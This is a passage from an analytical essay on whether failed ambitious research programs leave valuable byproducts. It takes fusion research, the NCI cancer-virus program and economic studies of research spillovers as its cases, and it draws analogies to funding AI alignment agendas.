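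That makes fusion an awkward precedent for the byproduct argument. Its byproducts came from a program that may still succeed, so they are weak evidence of what remains after a program has closed. The byproducts people usually cite are also decades old.

### Instabilities and chaos

In 1951 the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer began a secret fusion project at Princeton for the Atomic Energy Commission, which later became the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so Spitzer planned to hold them in a stellarator, a ring-shaped device with external coils that twist the field. It leaked badly, and *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) calls the confinement in Princeton's stellarators of the 1960s "terrible". According to *Adjoint methods for stellarator shape optimization and sensitivity analysis* (2020), the laboratory converted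 its Model C stellarator into a tokamak after promising results from the Soviet T-3.

A tokamak drives a large current through the plasma itself, and that current can wreck it. If the column of plasma bends slightly, the magnetic field grows stronger on the inside of the bend than on the outside and pushes the bend further out. Martin Kruskal at Princeton and Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow each found the limit that prevents the worst of these kinks. In a ring of radius R with plasma of radius a, let B₁ be the field along the ring and B₂ the field that the current creates around the plasma. Stability requires

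aB₁ / (RB₂) > 1,

so a field line has to go the long way round the ring more than once for every turn it makes the short way. A stronger current increases B₂, and the rule therefore limits the current.

Some of this theory would have come without fusion research, because astronomers needed to understand hot magnetized gas to explain the sun, and after 1958 other researchers needed to understand it to explain the radiation belts around the Earth. My best guess is that the general theory would have arrived about a decade later, though five or twenty years would also be reasonable estimates. But hardly anyone would have worked out the detailed rules for running a tokamak for another purpose. Those rules have little use outside fusion, so they will remain mostly unused if fusion never becomes practical.

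Shafranov's work raises a further difficulty, because physicists would still have had the kink limit from Moscow without Princeton. A funder seldom decides whether a whole field will exist, and one program in a crowded field deserves less credit than the field does.

Outside users got more from a side problem. A stellarator lacks the symmetry that keeps a tokamak's field lines in order, so Spitzer's theorists had to find out whether a line would stay on its surface as it went round and round. Escande (2016), in *Contributions of plasma physics to chaos and nonlinear dynamics*, traces much of the physics of chaos to this question. In 1952 Kruskal studied the points at which a line crosses a fixed slice of the ring. Each crossing determines the next, so the problem becomes one of applying the same rule over and over. The best-known rule of this kind is the standard map:

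p′ = p + K sin θ, θ′ = θ + p′.

When K is small, most starting points trace smooth curves, which act as walls that other points cannot cross. As K grows, the walls break up and points wander chaotically through the gaps. In 1979 John Greene, who was interested in stellarator fields, found a way to calculate very accurately the K at which the last wall breaks up, about 0.97. In a fusion device, field lines that wander like this let heat escape.

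Bryan Taylor, of Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, drew the map in 1968 with a programmable desk calculator and a mechanical plotter. He left it running over lunch and returned to find a plot of regular and chaotic regions. He did not think the work was suitable for publication, so he put the figures in a progress report, and others circulated them.

Mathematicians had known for decades that regular and chaotic motion could mix in this way, and the standard map itself had appeared in work on particle accelerators in 1960. But Escande argues that accelerator designers only had to avoid chaos, whereas fusion researchers had to understand it because it was already carrying their plasma away. Astronomers benefited too. Michel Hénon was at Princeton when he and Carl Heiles showed that a star's path around a galaxy can be chaotic, and they thanked Kruskal in their paper. Escande is a plasma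 physicist reviewing his own field's contributions, and the earlier accelerator work suggests that the methods would have come within some years anyway. Still, no funder in 1951 would have thought to commission them.

### Solitons and the Korteweg–de Vries equation

Solitons have a more tangled history. In 1895 Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries published an equation for waves in shallow water, which in later notation is

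uₜ + uuₓ + δ²uₓₓₓ = 0.

Here u is the height of the wave, and the subscripts mark rates of change in time and space. The middle term makes taller parts of the wave travel faster, so its front steepens. The last term spreads the wave out into ripples. When the two effects balance, a single hump can travel without changing shape.

In *Interaction of "Solitons" in a Collisionless Plasma* (1965), Zabusky and Kruskal solved the equation numerically, starting from one smooth cosine wave. The front steepened and then broke into a train of pulses, with the taller ones moving faster. When a fast pulse caught up with a slow one, they passed through each other and came out almost unchanged in size and shape. Zabusky and Kruskal named the pulses solitons. Later, the solitons came nearly back into phase and almost re-formed the original wave.

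This explained a puzzle from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam had simulated a string of 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly among all the vibrations, but nearly all of it returned to the one where it started.

Two years later Clifford Gardner, Greene, Kruskal and Robert Miura published an exact solution in *Method for solving the Korteweg-deVries equation* (1967). It works for waves that level off quickly on both sides, and it borrows from quantum mechanics, in three steps:

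1. Treat the starting wave as if it were a force field acting on a quantum particle. Calculate how the field would reflect particles coming from far away, and at which energies it would trap one.
2. Work out how these quantities change as the wave moves. The trapping energies stay fixed, and everything else follows a simple formula.
3. Reconstruct the wave at any later time from the updated quantities, by solving a linear equation.

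Each trapping energy corresponds to one soliton. With the equation rescaled to uₜ + 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ = 0, an energy of −κ² gives a soliton of height 2κ² and speed 4κ², so one can work out from the starting wave which solitons will emerge. Others soon extended the method to more equations, and it became a standard tool in optics, fluid dynamics and particle physics.

Accounts differ on how much of this is owed to fusion research. In *The Korteweg-de Vries equation*, Miles (1981) traces the revival to the Los Alamos puzzle. In *Solitons, numerical experiments, and that mysterious lady*, Allen (2008) replies that the motive was to study waves in a magnetized plasma, and adds that he and John Adlam had found solitary waves in such a plasma in 1958. The 1965 paper supports both accounts, since its title mentions plasma and its text explains the Los Alamos result. It also cites a 1960 report by Gardner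 and a colleague at New York University's Courant Institute, who had derived the same equation for plasma waves. Gardner then helped to solve the equation in 1967, which is good evidence that the plasma work mattered.

The money came from several places as well. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for Kruskal's laboratory. Norman Zabusky worked for Bell Telephone Laboratories, and according to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), the calculations ran on Bell's IBM machines. Kruskal was in the field at all because of fusion. A 2007 obituary from SIAM, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, recalls that Spitzer hired him in 1951 because he saw that the project would need a mathematician. (During the same years Kruskal found the coordinates that removed a spurious singularity from the theory of black holes. Fusion paid his salary, but it did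 not supply that problem.)

By 1965 the equation had been in print for seventy years, though Miles notes that standard textbooks on water waves did not display it. By then, computers had made it possible to see how its solutions behaved, and Soviet physicists had been publishing on similar plasma waves by 1964, so somebody would probably have seen solitons within a few years. The exact method was less likely to be found by someone else, because it needed people who knew both plasma waves and quantum scattering and who cared about an equation that almost everyone had forgotten. The value of f in the formula for credit is close to zero.

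### Plasma etching

Chip manufacturers cut narrow trenches into silicon through gaps in a mask. Acid eats sideways as well as down. In a plasma etcher, a radio-frequency voltage breaks up a low-pressure gas into reactive fragments and ions. The fragments combine with silicon to form another gas, which a pump removes. The ions strike the wafer head-on, so they speed up the reaction at the bottom of the trench but barely affect its sides.

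This technology often appears on lists of the contributions of plasma physics, but its link to fusion is weak. *Plasma Surface Metallurgy of Materials Based on Double Glow Discharge Phenomenon* (2020) traces research on electrical discharges in gases back through Irving Langmuir, who named plasma, to Michael Faraday. Companies were using discharges in manufacturing before fusion had much to offer them. *From Basics to Frontiers* (2023) mentions a 1959 patent by the Radiation Research Corporation for depositing thin polymer films, and a later process for growing layers of silicon from a gas.

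Mussenbrock (2011) writes in *Modeling and simulation of ion energy distribution functions in technological plasmas* that the basic concepts behind today's low-pressure plasma sources were in place by the 1960s. The first etchers cut about equally in all directions. The turning point came in 1979, when John Coburn and Harold Winters of IBM published experiments showing that a reactive gas and an ion beam together removed silicon far faster than the sum of their separate rates.

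Chip makers knew what they wanted and paid for it themselves, so f is close to one. The physics also differs from fusion's, because most of the gas in an etcher stays neutral and fairly cool. Fusion laboratories probably trained some of the people and developed some of the measuring methods, but I know of no evidence that etching would have come noticeably later without them. A funder should give fusion little or no credit for etching.

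### Why not pay for plasma physics?

The strongest objection to counting fusion's byproducts is that whoever wants plasma physics should fund plasma physics. In his 1963 essay *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed internal and external criteria for deciding which fields to fund. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are its technological, social and scientific merit to people outside the field.

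By these criteria, the value of the energy and the chance of getting it have to justify the money spent on fusion reactors. If that case is weak, good plasma physics doesn't make up for it, because a funder can support the physics without building reactors. The same reasoning applies to an AI alignment agenda whose supporters fall back on the mathematics it will produce. If they value the agenda for its mathematics, it should compete for funding with other mathematics.

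Etching fits this objection fully, because the people who used it paid for it directly. Low-temperature plasma research has not been able to rely on fusion for support since then, either. *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* (2020) still called for the field to have its own program.

The objection works less well for solitons. A committee asking in 1960 which fields were ready for exploitation would not have picked a water-wave equation from 1895. Weinberg himself also measured a field's scientific merit by how much it contributes to neighbouring fields, so byproducts can count towards it. Fusion theory did well by that standard. But a committee could only have known this afterwards, and Weinberg was writing for people who have to choose what to fund before they see the results.

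### Why have a goal at all?

If the valuable discoveries are unplanned, a funder might do better to support research without a set goal. Loeb (2012), in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, proposes that agencies give about 20% of their money to research centres with no programmatic goals. His main example is Bell Labs, which gave creative scientists freedom and produced the transistor, information theory and the CCD. He also recalls that a NASA panel in the early 1960s saw little point in an X-ray telescope because it expected the telescope to find only ordinary stars. The first X-ray satellite was launched a decade later, and astronomers have since found black holes and galaxy clusters in X-rays.

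Loeb still wants most money to go to goal-directed projects, and he insists that open research needs a steady supply of data, because without it theorists can build on one another's speculation for years. His examples are all successes, so they have the same weakness as NASA's magazine.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two AI researchers, go further in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. As kingcnut explains in *Review Essay*, they start with a robot in a maze. A robot that always moves closer to the exit gets stuck at the first wall it can only get around by moving away from the exit, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually finds its way around. Lehman and Stanley think ambitious goals are deceptive in the same way, because the steps that lead to them don't look like progress. Nobody trying to plan a computer in 1900 would have worked on radio detectors, yet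 these led to the vacuum tubes in ENIAC. The argument doesn't apply to modest goals, or to projects like the Moon landing, which engineers could break down into problems they knew how to approach.

If Lehman and Stanley are right, a complete-solution program is a poor way to reach its goal, and its byproducts appear when researchers stray from that goal. But the maze in their experiment is small, and in a very large one, a robot looking for novelty would spend nearly all its time in places nobody cares about. They therefore want researchers to follow what they find interesting, which leaves open where good taste in problems comes from.

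### What the goal supplied

One answer is that trying to achieve a hard goal forces researchers to solve problems they would not have chosen, and public support for the goal can pay for instruments and decades of work. Peiris (2026), in *Discovery is not the opposite of application*, gives an example from gravitational-wave research, which British agencies funded for over forty years before the first detection. The glass suspensions that Glasgow physicists built for the detectors led to a small gravity sensor that now monitors volcanoes. Peiris uses this example to defend curiosity-driven science, but the detectors had as definite a goal as any reactor. She doesn't ask what it would have cost to develop the gravity sensor alone.

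The reply holds up well for chaos. Leaking stellarators gave theorists a problem they could not avoid, and energy research had political support that classical mechanics, then deeply unfashionable among physicists, could never have attracted. The reply is about half right for solitons. Fusion brought Kruskal to Princeton and gave people a reason to study plasma waves, but the puzzle came from Los Alamos and the computers came from Bell, which is Loeb's model of open research. For etching, the hard goal was making better chips, and the chip industry already had that goal.

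The discoveries about chaos and solitons both depended on researchers having freedom as well as a goal. Taylor was playing with a new plotter, and Kruskal spent years on an equation that would not help heat a plasma. A manager who allowed only reactor work would have stopped both. Someone who funds an ambitious program partly for its byproducts should therefore check that its researchers are free to pursue side problems they find.

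These two byproducts also cost only a few salaries and some computer time, while much of the fusion budget went into building and running machines. The theorists needed the machines to some extent, since the leaks gave them their problems, but a fraction of the spending would have given them plenty of leaks to study. The prospect of energy therefore has to justify the reactor money. A funder considering an alignment agenda can ask the researchers to list the byproducts they expect, and find out what each would cost to fund separately. Any byproduct they can name in advance adds no more than that price to the value of funding the agenda.

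## How large are the spillovers? The War on Cancer and studies of public research money

Part of the American cancer effort has ended, unlike fusion research. From 1964 to 1978, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, looked for viruses that cause human cancer in order to develop a vaccine. It found no virus behind cancer in general and produced no such vaccine. But the search helped biologists discover that normal cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous.

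The NCI is one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and economists have measured how often NIH grants for one disease help with another. They use the term "spillovers" for benefits of research spending that fall outside the funded purpose or go to someone other than the funded recipient. Funders can use these studies alongside the case histories.

### The hunt for a human cancer virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous, a pathologist in New York, reported that he had ground up a chicken's tumor, passed it through a filter too fine for bacteria, and given other chickens tumors with what came through. Few cancer researchers followed this up. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, dates the change in interest to 1953, when others confirmed that a virus from mice with leukemia could cause the disease in healthy mice. Then the polio vaccine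 arrived sooner than most experts had predicted, and many good virologists needed a new problem to work on.

None of this showed that a human cancer virus existed. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT who wrote *A Contagious Cause* (2019), searched the medical literature and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded people, and found none. The program began as the Special Virus Leukemia Program and soon became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that it was a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Its leaders argued that cancer was killing too many people for the NCI to wait for agreement. They borrowed planning methods from the Defense Department and NASA, and prepared for every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass-producing the vaccine.

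MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the program's cost at more than $6.5 billion over 15 years, in 2017 dollars. That looks high for the program's contracts alone. The contracts came to $42 million in fiscal 1972, or about $250 million in 2017 prices, and fifteen years at that rate would cost less than $4 billion. The larger figure may include other research on cancer viruses, or use a price index that rose faster. On either figure, the byproducts would have to be worth far more than those of Hilbert's program to justify the cost.

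Most of the money went to contracts, in which the government specifies the work, rather than grants, for which scientists propose their own. So many scientists objected that in 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* described the committee's findings in March 1974. The people who reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. Renewal was almost automatic, and some of the research was poor. The program's targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its funds kept growing, and the Zinder committee thought the program had become "an end in itself".

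The committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the NCI was spending the right amount on virology. But the $42 million in 1972 went to only 131 contracts, while the whole of NIH spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, so the average contract was about five times the size of the average grant. The committee wanted to end all existing contracts within three years and let anyone compete for the money. It also complained that highly qualified scientists could not get certain reagents because they were not in the program. That complaint matters when counting byproducts, because outside scientists needed access to the program's materials to build on them.

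*State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) dates the end of the program to 1978, but some contracts continued after that. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980* (1979) announced further reductions for 1982.

Viruses cause some human cancers. MIT News puts the share at about one case in six, though that figure seems to include cancers caused by bacteria. Vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent many of the viral cases. The program still missed its goal, because the NCI had hoped for a vaccine against cancer at large, and its advisers were not much interested in a smaller success. Scheffler describes a review in 1978 at which Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus while studying blood proteins, defended the prospects of a vaccine. David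 Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, replied that even preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer at home. The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the most useful measures against cancer anywhere.

### How a chicken virus led to human cancer genes

The program's most famous byproduct concerns the virus Rous had found. Rous sarcoma virus is a retrovirus, so it carries its genes as RNA and copies them into DNA once inside a cell. Three of its genes let it reproduce, and a fourth, src, makes the infected cell cancerous.

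In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt published an experiment on where src comes from. It used Vogt's mutant viruses, which lacked most of src and could still reproduce but no longer caused tumors. It also relied on the fact that two single strands of DNA or RNA with matching sequences pair up into a double strand.

1. The team made a radioactive DNA copy of the normal virus's RNA, in short single strands that between them covered all its genes.

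2. They mixed these strands with RNA from the mutant virus. Strands copied from the three reproductive genes found partners and paired up. Strands copied from src had nothing to pair with.

3. They ran the mixture through a column of a mineral that holds on to double strands and lets single ones through. What came through was a nearly pure probe for src.

4. They took DNA from normal, uninfected chicken cells, heated it to separate its strands, and added the probe. It paired with the chicken DNA, so normal chickens have a gene closely related to src.

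5. They repeated the test with quail, turkey, duck and emu. The probe paired with DNA from all of them, but the more distantly a bird is related to the chicken, the less heat it took to pull the pairs apart, which means that the sequences matched less well. Probes for the rest of the virus found little to match outside the chicken.

The comparison with other birds showed where the gene had come from. If an ancient virus had infected chickens and left src behind, the virus's other genes should have turned up alongside it, and there would be no reason to expect src in emus. The ancestors of chickens and emus separated many millions of years ago, so src must be an ordinary bird gene at least that old, which Rous sarcoma virus had picked up from a chicken cell.

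In 1969 two NCI virologists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, had suggested that every cell inherits dormant genes from ancient tumor viruses, and that chemicals, radiation or ageing can switch them on. They called the gene that makes a cell cancerous an oncogene. After 1976 biologists still thought every normal cell carries a potential cancer gene, but no longer thought a virus had put it there. On this view, a chemical or a copying error that alters the gene can cause cancer, as the chicken virus does. This explained why most people with cancer have not caught it from anyone.

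In 1982 several laboratories found that a gene from a human bladder tumor differed from its normal version by a single letter of DNA and was related to a gene in a rat tumor virus. Gleevec, a very successful leukemia drug approved in 2001, blocks the protein made by a gene that researchers first found in a mouse leukemia virus.

### Who paid for the discovery

Scheffler and Aviles argue that oncogenes came directly out of the virus program, although the usual account treats them as a break with it. The NCI's scientists had to explain to their managers and to other scientists why no human virus was turning up, and they moved towards a theory that placed the cause in the cell. This argument fits the 1969 hypothesis well, since Huebner ran part of the program. Bishop and Varmus then set out to test an idea that the program's staff had proposed, much as Gödel was working on Hilbert's problem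 when he found his theorems.

The experiment itself is harder to attribute to a single funder. Bishop and Varmus's laboratory in San Francisco had ordinary NIH grants and support from the American Cancer Society, a charity, as well as a contract from the virus program. The laboratory would probably have done similar work without the contract.

The experiment also needed reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies a retrovirus's RNA into DNA. Most biologists had assumed that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA and never back. Howard Temin, at the University of Wisconsin, had believed otherwise since the early 1960s. In 1970 he and Baltimore separately broke open virus particles and added the building blocks of DNA, some of them radioactive. Radioactive DNA formed, but not if they had destroyed the virus's RNA first, so something in the particle was copying that RNA into DNA.

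President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the War on Cancer, in December 1971. Reverse transcriptase had already been discovered by then, so the war deserves no credit for it, although lists of the war's achievements often include it. The virus program was older and deserves a little credit, because Baltimore thanked NCI staff in his paper, including one of the program's leaders, for helping him get the mouse virus he used. But he and Temin both worked on ordinary grants, and opponents of centrally planned cancer research used the discovery as an example during the debate over the act.

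The program may deserve the most credit for supplying research materials. Baker lists cell lines, purified viruses, antibodies, special breeds of animals and banks of human tissue, most of which nobody sold at the time. When the program began, researchers were working with contaminated cultures and mislabelled cells, and the program paid for quality control. Joseph Beard's laboratory in Florida grew a bird leukemia virus in bulk under contract and sent its reverse transcriptase to molecular biologists across the country. Many of them used it to copy and clone genes that had nothing to do with cancer, so they count fully as outside users. Even Zinder's committee wanted the program to keep supplying materials, provided they were open to everyone. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, complained in 1982 of an "unfair public misconception" that the program had failed.

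Baker helped to plan the program and directed the NCI when Nixon signed the act, so he is defending his own work. Other groups' progress toward finding oncogenes is better evidence of how much the program mattered. In 1979 Robert Weinberg's group at MIT took DNA from mouse cells that a chemical had made cancerous and put it into normal-looking mouse cells, some of which then became cancerous too. This method could find cancer genes without a virus, and it led to the bladder tumor gene of 1982. On that evidence, biologists would have reached oncogenes three to six years later without the 1976 experiment. Without the whole program, the delay might have been longer, because the mouse cells that Weinberg's group used came from the NCI's virus laboratories. Scheffler thinks the links between retroviruses and the genetics of cancer would not have appeared "for quite a while otherwise".

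The research that led to oncogenes was also cheap by the standards of cancer research. The National Library of Medicine notes that cancer virology received modest funding compared with the search for chemotherapy drugs. According to an obituary of Baker in The Cancer Letter, the NCI's budget had reached $378 million by the end of his three years in charge, so the virus contracts made up about a ninth of it.

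### From cancer viruses to HIV

AIDS appeared in 1981, three years after the virus program ended, and its cause turned out to be a retrovirus. In 1983 a team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris grew cells from a patient's lymph node and found reverse transcriptase in the fluid around them, which told the team that a retrovirus was present. Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI had reported the first human retrovirus in 1980 and had earlier found the growth factor that keeps the relevant white blood cells alive in a dish. In 1984 Gallo's laboratory published strong evidence that the new virus causes AIDS, along with a way to grow enough of it for a blood test. Blood banks began screening the following year.

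Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's research on AIDS, later said that what scientists knew about the disease came from people who had studied viral genes and cancer many years before. The NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien credited the virus program's money in particular. Baker quotes both men, who worked for the agency that had spent the money. Still, the technical link is not in doubt, because the Paris team could not have run their test before 1970. Without that test, somebody would still have found HIV, perhaps with an electron microscope, but probably not within two years of the first reported cases.

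The value of arriving early is enormous here, because every month without a blood test meant more infections from transfusions. The virus program's share of that value is smaller, because the test came from Temin and Baltimore's grants. The program mainly contributed by keeping many people working on retroviruses through the 1970s, when nobody knew of one that infected humans. Nobody could have commissioned this byproduct in advance, so it counts much as solitons do in the formula for credit in the section on fusion.

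The first AIDS drug also came from a failure. The chemist Jerome Horwitz made AZT in 1964 with NCI money as a treatment for cancer, but it didn't work. It had no medical use until the 1980s, when, during an epidemic that nobody had foreseen, researchers found that it blocks reverse transcriptase in HIV. Regulators approved it in 1987.

### How far did the War on Cancer fail?

The wider war aimed to cure cancer, and some of its supporters hoped to do it by 1976. But the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from that peak, according to The ASCO Post's report on the American Cancer Society's latest figures. According to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths. The Society still expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer this year.

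Five-year survival has also risen, from 49% in the mid-1970s (Cancer Research Institute, *Cancer in 2026*) to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021 (American Cancer Society, *ACS Annual Statistics Report*, 2026). Survival rates can mislead, because someone whose doctor finds a tumor two years earlier counts as surviving two years longer even if they die on the same day. The death rate is a better guide because it doesn't have this problem.

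The Society attributes the fall in deaths largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Only better treatment depends mainly on the laboratory research that the war was supposed to pay for. (The NCI's advisers did try to address smoking, but The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked their resolution on cigarettes and lung cancer.) The war fell far short of a cure but partly succeeded, so its better treatments count as progress towards the goal. Only its virus program is a good precedent for byproducts of failure.

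### What $10 million in NIH grants leads to

Case histories can show how a byproduct came about, but not the usual return on research money. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because the money goes to fields that already look promising. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using the way NIH distributes grants. Review committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, but only those above it get any money.

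Azoulay and colleagues looked at applications within 25 places of each cutoff. They grouped them by disease, scientific approach and year, and treated each group as a field. If only luck were involved, half of each field's applications in this range would succeed. A field with N such applications and an average grant of G should therefore receive NG/2. If it actually receives F, its windfall is

W = F − NG/2.

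If a field has ten applications near the cutoff, at $1.6 million each, and seven succeed, it receives $11.2 million instead of the expected $8 million, a windfall of $3.2 million. In tests on about 9,300 observations, a field's windfall in one year did not predict its total funding in the year before or after, as one would expect if windfalls were close to random.

The next step was to count later patents by drug and biotechnology companies in areas related to each field's research, whether or not the patents cited any NIH-funded paper. This wider count matters because public money might replace money companies would have spent themselves. An extra $10 million in grants led to 2.7 more patents. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3.

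Azoulay and colleagues conclude that about half of the effect on patents is outside the funded disease, which is the most useful result for a funder interested in byproducts. They give the example of an NCI grant to study cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who work on tissue regeneration. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 more patents for the disease that the institute was responsible for and 2.2 more for other diseases. These two figures add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so the exact split is unreliable.

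The value of the patents is more uncertain than their number. Very few lead to a drug. An extra $10 million produced about 0.054 more patents linked to an approved drug, a drug has about eight patents on average, and lifetime sales of a new drug averaged $3.47 billion. That gives

(0.054 / 8) × $3.47 billion ≈ $23 million

in sales. A different method, based on how the stock market values patents, gives about $30 million, which is probably too high. Neither figure measures what the drugs are worth to patients, and research that never leads to a patent counts for nothing. Azoulay and colleagues decline to name a rate of return because it would suggest more confidence than they have.

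Azoulay and colleagues found large benefits in areas the funding had not targeted. But the money went to ordinary grants, many of them for basic research, and the study does not report separately on projects that failed. In the condition b − c > qT − pS, b stands for the ambitious program's byproducts and c for those of the alternative. The study measured something close to c, so the large benefits it found are not clear evidence for funding ambitious programs.

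A related study of NIH grants comes a little closer to comparing targeted with untargeted research. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that about 35% of grants for disease-oriented research led to patents, compared with 30% of other grants. The gap is small, and a disease-oriented grant is much more modest than a program to cure the disease.

### Energy grants and the space race

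Two other studies use similar methods in other fields. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022), by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, examines Energy Department grants to small companies. Some American states match these federal grants with their own money, so two companies with similar projects can receive different amounts because of their location rather than the promise of their technology. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the department's calls for proposals with the wording of patents, which let them look for effects both in the technologies the department had asked for and in more distant ones. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced about three more, many of them in technologies quite unlike the original target.

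The three-to-one ratio comes from grants for definite products. If small, practical projects produce spillovers this large, an ambitious program needs very large byproducts to stand out. The ratio also counts every patent equally, though a rival's patent on a minor variation may add little.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied a larger program, the space race, in *Moonshot* (2023). They used declassified American intelligence reports to identify the space technologies the Soviet Union was working on, then found American cities and industries that had specialized in similar technologies before the space race began. NASA sent more work to those places because of what the Soviets were doing, not because local manufacturing was about to boom. Manufacturing output, jobs and investment grew faster there than elsewhere, but the gains were about the same size as those from government spending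 that involves no research. The General Accounting Office had raised this objection to NASA's claims in 1977 but lacked the data to test it.

This study measures local industry and would miss most of the benefit from an invention like the camera sensor, which spread worldwide decades later. Apollo also reached its goal, so the results don't bear directly on failed programs. They still suggest that a funder should not count jobs and factory output as byproducts of ambitious research, because almost any spending on that scale would have produced them.

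### Studies of unexpected findings

*Serendipity* (2018), by the science policy researcher Ohid Yaqub, classifies unexpected discoveries by whether the researchers were looking for something definite and whether they solved the problem they had in mind or a different one. The NCI was looking for something definite and found the answer to a different question. The classification helps to describe cases, but a funder can't use it to estimate how common each kind of discovery is.

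In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) used a change in how libraries shelved journals as a natural experiment. Until about 1980, North American libraries shelved most journals alphabetically by title, but shelved those named after an organization under the organization's name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore under A. New rules moved it to J, and scientists who went to fetch it found unfamiliar journals beside it. Libraries made the change at different times between 1979 and 1989, so Nahm and colleagues could compare universities that had moved their journals with others that hadn't yet. They followed about 2.4 million publications by more than 500,000 scholars at 115 universities.

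After the move, scholars whose earlier work suggested an open mind cited more unfamiliar and more recent work, and their papers became more innovative than those of their less open colleagues. Scholars with deep experience in one subject fell back on older references they already knew. Their papers were not significantly more or less innovative than those of less experienced scholars.

This suggests that a funder who hopes for byproducts would do well to hire people who follow side problems, as Kruskal and Taylor did. But a change in what sits nearby on a library shelf is a very small influence compared with ten years on a failing research program, and citations are only a loose proxy for useful discoveries.

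### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether failed attempts at complete solutions produce more spillovers than ordinary research does. The economists measured the effect of slightly more money for ordinary grants, or of a space program that succeeded, because they needed many similar projects and close to random variation in funding. Ambitious programs are few, differ from one another in almost every way, and get funded because somebody believes in them rather than by chance.

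Even basic records of such programs are poor. Price, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *People, Places & Things*, write that evaluators usually describe research programs through lists of projects, counts of outputs, or stories told afterwards. They mapped 23 programs of ARPA-E, an American agency for ambitious energy research, as networks of people, institutions, papers and patents. The maps show the connections each program made, but the researchers say they do not try to infer its effects.

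A useful study would list ambitious programs when they began, before anyone knew which would succeed. It would match each one with ordinary grants in the same field and year, then count what outsiders had used from both after ten or twenty years. For example, the virus program's $42 million would have paid for about 700 more NIH virology grants in 1972, at that year's average size. Such grants had already led to the discovery of reverse transcriptase, but the additional 700 would have gone to weaker applications, and none would have paid Joseph Beard to supply the enzyme to other researchers.

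Until someone does that work, a funder should assume that a dollar of ambitious research produces about as much spillover as a dollar of ordinary research in the same field. Assuming more requires a specific reason, such as a shared tool or a stock of materials that the program will give away and that no single grant would cover.

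## How often do failed programs leave little?

Hilbert's program, fusion research and the hunt for cancer viruses became standard examples because they had useful byproducts. People illustrating the byproduct argument look for programs with famous byproducts, and few historians write about programs that left nothing. Because of this selection bias, a collection full of useful failures is not evidence that useful failures are common.

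A funder needs the base rate, which is the share of all failed ambitious programs that leave something valuable. The invented table below shows two very different histories that include the same three famous stories.

| | High base rate | Low base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed ambitious programs | 6 | 300 |
| Left a famous byproduct | 3 | 3 |
| Left nothing, and nobody remembers them | 3 | 297 |
| Base rate | 50% | 1% |

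Someone who has heard only the three stories cannot tell which history is real. If a famous byproduct is worth $100 million, the average failure leaves byproducts worth $50 million in the first history and $1 million in the second.

In practice people remember a few of the duds as well. Let r be the base rate, m the chance that people remember a failed program with a valuable byproduct, and k the chance that they remember one without. Among the programs people remember, the share that left something valuable is

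rm / (rm + (1 − r)k).

With r = 0.1, m = 0.9 and k = 0.02, this comes to 0.83, so five out of six remembered programs left something valuable, although only one in ten of all programs did.

The argument can hold even if failed programs rarely leave anything valuable, because the value of what failure leaves (B in the funding inequality) depends on how much byproducts are worth as well as how often they occur. If one failed program in a hundred leaves something worth $10 billion and the rest leave nothing, the average is $100 million per program. Computability theory may be one of these rare, valuable byproducts. But an average that depends on such rare cases is very hard to estimate, and someone who funds a single program will most likely get nothing.

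The economists' studies of research grants do not give a value for r, so the best available check is to look at programs with worse records. The three below are not a random sample either, since one is famous for its byproduct and another for its waste.

### Cyc

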